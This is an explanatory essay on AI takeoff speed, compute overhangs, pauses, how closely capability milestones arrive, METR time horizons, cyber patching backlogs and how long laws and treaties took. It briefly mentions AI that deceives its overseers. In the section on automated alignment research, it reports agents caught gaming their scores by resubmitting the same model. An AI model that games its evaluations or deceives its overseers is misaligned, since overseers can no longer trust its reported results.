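Gloor concludes that opponents of limits on training runs must either be confident that transformative AI will not arrive during the ramp-up or accept a high risk of disaster if it does, in exchange for a slower takeoff if it arrives later. He thinks such confidence is unwarranted. He also doubts that the exchange is worthwhile, because slowing down too late would be an irrecoverable mistake, while slowing down too early might do little harm.

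The second half of that claim is less certain than the first, because a limit that starts early and later collapses could release years of accumulated computing power at once. Gloor proposes limits that rise over time and a commission of experts that could authorise larger training runs, which would reduce this danger somewhat.

Gloor also considers a case in which an early start might have helped. Suppose a developer had spent billions of dollars to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, many years earlier. Capabilities and research on keeping AI under control would both have been further ahead, and Gloor grants that people could plausibly prefer that world. But he argues that the comparison doesn't carry over to the present, because nobody knows whether the current ramp-up will end before AI becomes dangerous.

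### Davidson's model of takeoff

The invented example leaves out better algorithms and the help that AI gives to AI research. Tom Davidson included both in a detailed model for a 2023 report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Most of this period comes before human-level AI. Davidson's best guess was that the next period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, would last less than a year.

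The model tracks "effective compute", which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run.

Davidson's best guess was that the 100% level needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level, or four tenfold steps, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He first estimated that, without help from AI, developers would take about 0.7 steps a year while they could still devote a growing share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run, and about 0.4 steps a year once that share reached its limit.

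At these rates, the more developers can still increase the share, the shorter the takeoff. If they couldn't increase it at all, four steps at 0.4 a year would take 10 years. If they could increase it tenfold, the takeoff would last about 7.5 years, close to Davidson's rough estimate of 8. If they could increase it at least fiftyfold, they would keep the faster rate throughout and finish in under 6 years.

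AI's contribution to research reduces all these figures. In Davidson's full model, the takeoff lasted about 5 years with his best-guess settings. When he ran the model many times with different settings, the median was about 3 years. The takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

Davidson drew two conclusions about timing that at first seem contradictory. The first is that the easier human-level AI is to build, the faster the takeoff will be. If human-level AI needs relatively little effective compute, the distance to it from the 20% level must also be fairly small. Developers will also reach the 20% level while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, and they can cross much of the remaining distance just by increasing that share. In this case, early AI and fast takeoff go together, contrary to OpenAI's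 argument.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) reaches the second conclusion, that an earlier arrival goes with a slower takeoff. If the difficulty of reaching the 100% level is fixed, a slower takeoff means that weaker but useful AI appears sooner and speeds up the remaining research. In his model, making the takeoff two years shorter delays the 100% level by three years. For example, if AI would otherwise reach the 20% level in 2030 and the 100% level in 2035, the shorter takeoff would move those dates to 2035 and 2038.

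Both conclusions compare worlds in which the technology is different. The first varies how hard human-level AI is to build, and the second varies how much easier the 20% level is. No company can choose either. The conclusions help estimate how long the takeoff will last, but they don't show what would happen if OpenAI spent more next year.

In a 2023 report, Davidson estimated that developers could still increase the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expected that factor to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. If he was right, there is more room for a rapid increase in that share if AI arrives in the 2020s than if it arrives in the 2030s.

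### What more investment and a pause would do

A smaller model addresses the effect of extra spending directly. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds up three contributions to capability:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency).

In the post's model, early investment makes takeoff faster, contrary to its author's expectation. Takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, when AI can do more than about 90% of cognitive work. If more of the progress to that level comes from spending, less has to come from better software, so more software improvements remain to be made when takeoff begins. Developers can then make those improvements quickly, since they need no new factories.

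Extra investment also pays for larger clusters of chips. Once a developer has trained a system, it can use the same cluster to run many copies of the system as AI researchers. The author assumes that a hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many copies.

In one scenario, investment uses up its room for growth three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff then rises from 25.5 to 28 tenfold increases a year without the extra researchers, and from 24 to 52 with them. These speeds are not forecasts, and the author set several of the numbers arbitrarily. The direction of the change deserves more weight than its size, and it holds only if AI arrives before spending reaches its limit. If spending would have reached the limit before then anyway, investing early doesn't affect the speed of takeoff and gives researchers longer to study capable systems.

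A reader of the post objected that the room for spending is not fixed. World spending on AI chips was doubling every couple of years, so that room would have less time to grow if a developer increased its share quickly. This is a reasonable defence of OpenAI's position if the developer uses chips that would have existed anyway. But if its orders pay for new chip factories, they add to the stock of chips, which the argument depends on keeping small.

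In the same model, a pause can also make the takeoff faster if it mainly stops work on algorithms. Hardware and budgets continue to grow, so developers later reach the takeoff level with less efficient software and more improvements left to make. A pause on building chips would work differently, so it matters exactly what a proposed pause would stop.

Idle hardware is the main concern when a single laboratory pauses and its suppliers do not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same takeoff model as Gan, assumes that a laboratory's computing power keeps growing while it pauses. Suppose a laboratory stops for 12 months and meanwhile doubles its computing power. If it then works twice as fast, the next 6 months of research takes 3 months, so the pause delays the completion of that research by 9 months rather than 12.

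This catching up lowers state risk at the later levels, as Gan points out, so it adds danger overall only if transition risk rises steeply enough with speed. Gan also cites the AI Futures Project, which warns that an international agreement that leaves computing power unused could lead to a very fast takeoff when it ends, because developers could then use everything they have accumulated.

The size of the stock depends on how buyers respond to a pause. A short pause at one laboratory would hardly affect orders for chips. If every developer stopped for several years, many buyers would cancel their orders, and governments could restrict chip production as part of the agreement to pause. The ten-year example above, in which hardware improves at its usual pace while nobody uses it for AI, is therefore close to a worst case.

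### Forethought's comparison of early and late arrival

Forethought disagrees with OpenAI about which arrival date goes with a slow takeoff. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought expects the takeoff to be fastest in the 2027 world and probably slowest in the 2045 world.

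One reason is that AI can improve itself by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. Software is the quickest to improve because it needs no new factories, and AI will probably learn to do the quicker kinds of work first. A takeoff in 2027 would therefore rely mostly on software, while one in 2045 would be more likely to rely on chip production. The other reason is that if each improvement is difficult or expensive, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards, which matches Davidson's first conclusion.

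Forethought also estimates that, if humans keep control of AI, the future would be 30–50% better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and 55–90% better than in the 2045 world, so it does not conclude that later is always better. The main drawback of 2027 is a greater danger that a few people seize extreme power, while in 2045 it is that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence over the outcome.

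Forethought expects humans to be more likely to keep control in the two later worlds, but it sees one considerable advantage in an early arrival. Today's systems gain a deep understanding of human values by learning from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to control. AI that arrives much later might learn in some other way and lack this advantage.

Like Davidson, Forethought compares different worlds rather than different policies. In its 2045 world, AI may arrive late because it is hard to build. A law that delayed an easy technology until 2045 would not make it harder to build. If better algorithms would have come easily in 2027, they might come just as easily when the law expired, and developers would have far more hardware to run them on. The comparison weakens OpenAI's claim that an early arrival points to a slow takeoff, but it doesn't show that deliberate delay would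 slow the takeoff.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures suggest that the ramp-up is still under way. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are expected to raise their combined capital spending from about $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...*). At that rate of growth, 77% a year, spending would double in about 15 months. Davidson had guessed that world spending on computing power for AI would double roughly every three years once investors recognised its potential. Capital spending is only a rough guide to computing power, because it includes buildings and other equipment as well as AI chips.

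Companies had clearly not reached their spending limit in 2025, since they could still increase spending this quickly. If human-level AI arrives while spending is still growing at this pace, the first row of the earlier table is the best guide. In that case, developers will still be able to spend much more after it arrives, and hurrying now will mostly make it arrive sooner.

This pace cannot last long, however. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass $2 trillion in 2028, more than 2% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. A slowdown within a few years is therefore plausible. If human-level AI arrives around that time, OpenAI's argument becomes much stronger, because today's spending would have used up room for growth that would otherwise have made a rapid takeoff possible. People who accept this reasoning can therefore still disagree about whether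 to hurry, depending on whether they expect human-level AI in 2028 or 2035.

Spending figures don't show how many chips are idle. Companies have a strong commercial reason to use expensive hardware as soon as it is ready, so a large unused stock seems unlikely at present. But developers can move busy chips to other jobs. In the scenario that *Agreements Have a Clock* takes from the AI Futures Project, a leading laboratory at full speed gives half its computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety. If it moved the other 45% to capability research as well, it would have nearly twice as much computing power for that research, a noticeable jump but far short of the hundredfold increase in the spending example. A government that combined the chips of several companies could produce a larger jump.

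OpenAI's expansion is difficult to reconcile with its 2023 argument that an early start would be safer because computing power would be scarce when human-level AI arrived. The forum post *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticised Altman's efforts to finance a large increase in chip production. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Deals on this scale are meant to make computing power plentiful. The 2023 essay had also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use to create new models.

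Defenders of the expansion reply that developers use each new batch of chips immediately and learn from the results, so capability rises steadily and no stock of unused chips builds up. They add that chips designed for today's AI may not suit a very different successor. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI now expects AGI to come through a series of steady improvements, where it once expected a single dramatic breakthrough.

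Steady improvement can still be very fast. Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that takeoff takes less than one year, and about a 60% chance that it takes less than five, even if capability rises without any jumps. The defence is also weaker after human-level AI arrives. Until then, chips that serve customers do little to speed up research. Afterwards, their owners could use them to run AI researchers, and twice as many chips could run about twice as many researchers. So buying more hardware probably makes the last part of the takeoff faster, even if every chip is in use from the day it is installed.

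## What is lost when capability milestones come closer together?

If heavy spending on chips speeds up the last part of takeoff, society will have less time between one level of AI capability and the next. The case against closer milestones is that many protections depend on people and institutions, which keep roughly their old pace while AI speeds up. The lost time would do no harm if every protection arrived proportionally sooner.

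### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

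If technology, thought and negotiation had all sped up tenfold, the same history would have happened sooner. A second version of the thought experiment therefore keeps technology's actual dates but has everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Fixed schedules have a similar effect. In late 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Designing the vaccine ten times faster would not have shortened the notice period.

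Forethought thinks something like this could happen. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the number of AI systems developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because running costs fell tenfold and computing power grew 2.5 times. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small part of it. But once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total will grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

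Making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, nearly doubling every year. The increase has to be this large because ideas get harder to find and extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. Forethought's cautious scenario still easily exceeds it. AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches the human total, which would be enough for more than 300 years of progress at the present rate.

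Thinking is only part of research, however, and the need for drug trials and laboratory equipment would hold some fields back. Forethought replies that the overall rate of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged, and that abundant AI labour would get more out of each experiment. This makes fast progress more believable but no safer, since many protections come from the fields that would lag.

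Two papers from September 2026 looked at how close AI is to speeding itself up in this way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In their model, this happens if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raises research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. It rests on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's own engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, though they think the figure has been rising. Forethought's cautious scenario doesn't depend on passing this threshold, because it assumes no such feedback loop.

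In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI took over all of AI research and development (R&D), the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks. Their calculation uses historical estimates of how much progress extra research effort brings, and it assumes that computing power and data don't run short. The historical estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas of AI research they cover, the plausible range includes values at which progress would gradually slow down instead.

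### Five milestones in a queue

Forethought argues that decisions would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, but doesn't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall. How much harm slow decisions do depends on how people organise their responses. Somebody has to notice a danger, understand it, agree with others on what to do, implement the decision and check that it works. Different teams can tackle separate dangers at the same time, with one working on pathogens while another secures software. But the steps within each response mostly have to happen in order, because a legislature can't sensibly agree on a remedy for a problem that nobody understands. Responses also have to queue when they need the same legislature, company safety team or small group of experts.

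Suppose that five milestones each create a danger that takes 12 months to deal with: 1 to notice it, 3 to understand it, 4 to agree on a response, 3 to implement it and 1 to check it. The numbers are made up. The same people do all the work and handle one milestone at a time.

| | Milestones 24 months apart | Milestones 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Months without protection, first to fifth milestone | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 |
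| Total | 60 milestone-months | 120 milestone-months |
| Most milestones unprotected at once | 1 | 3 |
| Time with at least one unprotected | 60 months | 60 months |

With gaps of 6 months, the second milestone arrives in month 6, while the responders are still busy with the first. They can't start on it until month 12 and don't finish until month 24, so it goes unprotected for 18 months. Each later milestone goes unprotected for 6 months longer than the one before it.

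In both columns, the world spends 60 months with at least one milestone unprotected, so the length of the dangerous period doesn't reveal the harm from shorter gaps. But if each unprotected milestone adds 1% a year to the hazard rate, the shorter gaps double cumulative risk from 0.05 to 0.10. Risk could rise further if the dangers make each other worse, as when an AI system that deceives its overseers can also break into computers. Responders can reduce the risk by addressing the most dangerous milestone first, although total exposure with the shorter gaps is 120 milestone-months in any order.

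Bringing milestones closer together does much less harm if they don't have to queue for the same responders. If each milestone had its own responders, it would be unprotected for 12 months at either speed, and the total would stay at 60 milestone-months. With gaps of 6 months, the whole series would be over in 36 months, so faster progress would shorten the dangerous period without changing the cumulative risk.

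Most real responses probably fall in between, with different people doing different steps, so scientists can study the second danger while politicians are still arguing about the first. A queue then forms only if milestones arrive faster than the slowest step can handle them. In this example the slowest step is agreement, which takes 4 months, so milestones 6 months apart cause no delay. If they are 3 months apart, protection against the fifth danger arrives 16 months after its milestone instead of 12.

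AI could also speed up the responses. With a single team and gaps of 6 months, cutting the response time from 12 months to 8 brings the total back down to 60 milestone-months, the same as when milestones came 24 months apart. Cutting it to 6 removes the queue and halves that total to 30. Protection therefore doesn't have to speed up as much as capability does. With a longer series of milestones, though, the response time would have to fall closer to 6 months to break even, because the backlog keeps growing while responses take longer than the gaps.

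### What the time is for

Reaching agreement may be the step that AI can speed up least. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that better machine learning will not by itself keep AGI away from people who would misuse it, or produce an agreement between the United States and China that removes the losing side's reason to start a war before the other gets AGI. They argue that this holds even if supporters of racing are right that technical safety research needs more advanced systems to study. Democratic lawmaking also needs public deliberation, and a race encourages companies and governments to keep secret what the public would need to discuss.

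There is some evidence that AI can help people with political discussion. This might shorten talks between two rival governments, but each would still need time to find out whether the other was keeping its promises.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether racing helps technical research. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the systems at each level of capability before developers replace them, so they will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any later level. Spending less time at each level lowers state risk but also reduces what researchers learn. Gan's calculation of the effects of a pause involves the same trade-off.

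A developer could make up for the lost time by assigning twice as many people and AI systems to safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers in a race will instead want to use most of their labour to improve capability. They add that much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, and finding that it is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop.

Some harms of change may also grow with its speed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the China Shock, the rapid growth of Chinese imports that put many American factory workers out of a job. An industry that shrinks over 20 years can lose much of its workforce through retirement, but one that shrinks over two years has to lay off people who had expected to stay.

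Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change could also give political elites a temporary increase in power, which they could use to take control of institutions. Even if the advantage later disappeared, the institutions might not recover. Small differences between developers would matter more too. A six-month lead is a quarter of a capability level when levels are 24 months apart, but two levels when they are 3 months apart. The paper lists these effects as plausible consequences and doesn't estimate their size.

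Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguish between steering, which means avoiding a danger (for example, by agreeing not to develop a certain weapon), and adapting, which means learning to live with a danger that already exists. When capability milestones come closer together, society has less time for both, but lost steering time is harder to make up for because some choices disappear once the technology exists.

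Adaptation is likely to be hardest where protection depends on physical work and the threat does not. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject the vaccine. The order of advances also matters, since AI that is good at biology may arrive before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

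Their other concern is that people will oversee AI development less closely as AI does more of it. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its R&D work that AI did largely on its own, with people giving only broad direction, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. People who no longer do the work may lose both the chance to find faults and the skill to recognise them. In the queue example, the response time was the same at either speed, but if Chan and colleagues are right, compression could make the first step, noticing the danger, take longer as milestones arrive faster.

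They also give several reasons why the effects might be milder. AI may far exceed humans in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society a warning. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep highly capable AI from transforming other technologies quickly. AI could also speed up safety research and help institutions adapt.

### Automated alignment research

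The last of these points is the main reply to the argument from compression, and researchers have begun to test it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to repair in small models. These are cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intend, and they included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

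For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, using what all five had learned. A method didn't count if it significantly damaged the model's abilities in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on their own proposals, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck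 inflates it somewhat. The repairs were partial. In two runs on the habit of agreeing with users, the agents closed about 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

Another trial is closer to what would happen during takeoff, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a set of safety tests, while the version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

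These results are impressive, but they cover only one part of the response. The agents could repair the faults because people had already noticed them, understood them and built tests for them. A fault that first appears in the most capable system has no test yet. If it shows up only after the system has worked independently for days, each experiment may take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

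Checking may take more effort too. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

In the queue example, suppose that AI reduces the 3 months of implementation to almost nothing and leaves the other steps unchanged. The response time falls from 12 months to 9. With gaps of 6 months, the total falls from 120 milestone-months to 75, which is still more than the 60 of the slower world. If AI also removes the 3 months that people need to understand the danger, the total falls to 30. Automated research could therefore outweigh the effects of compression, but it would have to do much more than repair faults that people have already described.

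### Cyber defence

Computer security should be a favourable case for defenders, because both sides work almost entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other there, though they note that human procedures may still slow defenders down.

Attack capability is growing fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measures it by the time horizon for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. The change raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better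 than either trend predicted. Anyone who had planned their defences around the November estimate would have had far less time than expected.

The trend is an imperfect guide to real attacks. It comes from self-contained tasks, only six of which take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 attempts, but nobody was defending the network and the attacker started inside it. But AISI limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

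Defenders can use the same models, and some have told AISI that they have become much better at finding flaws. But a flaw remains dangerous until the software's maker has written a fix, called a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has installed it.

Organisations are taking longer to install security patches. The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, looks at a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to install a patch everywhere rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix, according to SecurityWeek.

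Together, these figures suggest a growing backlog, with organisations repairing about as many flaws as before while the number arriving rose by half. An organisation that had 100 such flaws to deal with in 2024 would have fixed 38 and left 62 open. In 2025 it would have had 150, fixed 39 and left 111 open. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Saeed Abbasi (2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied more than a billion repair records for the study and sells tools for this kind of work.

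CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network. The study's researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to AI, although they expect new models to make the problem worse. The data predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so they show that defenders already had a growing backlog of unpatched flaws before the most capable AI attackers arrived.

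Better tools for finding software flaws can even add to the backlog of unrepaired ones. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes reports of flaws surging while the capacity to repair them stagnates. The backlog has forced some reporting programmes to close, including one for cURL, a widely used piece of free software.

Defenders gain most when AI finds a flaw before the software goes on sale, because customers then have no patch to install. The provider of an online service can also fix a flaw once for all its users. But a hospital that runs older software on its own machines has to test each patch and find a safe time to switch the equipment off. Unless AI also speeds up that work, the hospital will stay exposed for about as long as before, while attackers improve every few months.

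## How fast do institutions respond compared with AI progress?

Organisations take weeks to install a security patch, but many safeguards against AI will need a law or a treaty, which takes years. How much this delay matters depends partly on how far AI advances in the meantime.

### Measuring the pace of AI

The best-known measure of that advance is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. AI agents then try each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve crosses 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier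 AI Models* explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time agents spend on them, which is usually much less than a person would need.

A model with a two-hour time horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

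METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent models have improved faster. A dashboard by Dror Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time as 188 days over the whole series but 129 days, or just over four months, since 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 onwards. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time would multiply the horizon by about 35, and a four-month doubling time by 512.

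The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A larger set of tasks narrowed the range, but of the 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

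A reanalysis from November 2026 supports the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error could, however, move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The true doubling time could also be different if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

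### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, but most jobs are messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents completed its own researchers' tasks. Their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than March's had done on the shorter ones, so the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time roughly doubled, at least, in seven months.

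AI can handle only shorter tasks at a success rate that an employer might accept. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty tools and unclear instructions. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

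These findings are compatible. In OpenAI's October data, doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only 11 percentage points, so many of the failures probably have little to do with length. An agent can get much better at long tasks and still fail too many short ones to reach an 80% success rate.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When AI models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the results useful, although the best models had improved from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it in a year.

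The gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is only partly reassuring for institutions. Hackers know at once whether an attack has worked, so hacking is closer to METR's tasks than most office work is. Drafting a sound regulation depends much more on judgement, where AI remains weakest.

The pace may also be rising again. After an 11-week investigation, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this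 conclusion. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the increase.

### How long institutions have taken

The table uses clear public events because, for a law, the first sign of danger and the arrival of a working safeguard are both hard to date.

| Response | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act becomes law | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 39 months |
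| EU powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models | Same proposal | August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Same proposal | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Same proposal | August 2028 | 87 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | Takes effect, January 2027 | 22 months |
| Ozone treaty | Scientific warning, June 1974 | Entry into force, January 1989 | 14 years 6 months |
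| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | Entry into force, March 1970 | 24 years 7 months |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Virus genome published, January 2020 | First authorisation after a large trial, December 2020 | 11 months |

Response times for the AI laws are measured from the date each law was proposed. The true response times are longer, because someone had to notice a problem and decide what to do about it before proposing a law. For example, California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, took effect within a year of state senator Scott Wiener introducing it in January 2025. But Wiener had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counting from that first bill, California took 23 months.

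The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Writing a separate law might have taken even longer.

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk duties from August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. It became law in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU needed about eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to agree.

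American states can act faster than the EU, but some of a law's safeguards may start after the law takes effect. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under Illinois's SB 315, audits don't begin until 2028, and until someone checks a developer's safety plan, the public largely has to trust it.

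### Three older responses

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but an international agreement took much longer. In May 1985, British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989. At first it required only a halving of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, and governments had to strengthen it twice by the end of 1992.

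Efforts to control nuclear weapons began early but failed at first. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The treaty may well have kept the number of nuclear states low, but it came too late to prevent an arms race. Rivalry rather than ignorance caused the delay, since governments knew in 1945 what the bomb could do.

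The COVID-19 vaccine is the fastest case in the table, mainly because much of the work had been done beforehand. Scientists had developed the messenger RNA method over decades, and they knew from research on related coronaviruses which part of the virus to target. Regulators already had legal powers to authorise a medicine temporarily in an emergency. Manufacturing and distribution took longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

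The vaccine also dealt with a danger that governments could see and wanted to end. Rules restricting a profitable industry or a weapon that rivals also want are likely to take longer. Limits on advanced AI would restrict both, so the treaties are probably the better guide to how long international agreement on AI would take, while the vaccine is a better guide for protective technology.

### Counting in doublings

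The EU took 39 months to turn its proposal into law. Over that period, the time horizon would grow about 48-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 860-fold if it doubled every four.

METR's measurements fall in between. In its original data, the horizon rose from about 9 seconds for GPT-3, the best-known model when the Commission made its proposal, to about 18 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly before the law came into force. That is a 120-fold increase, or about seven doublings. The four-month rate mainly describes the later years, so it is a poor guide to this period but more relevant to a law proposed now.

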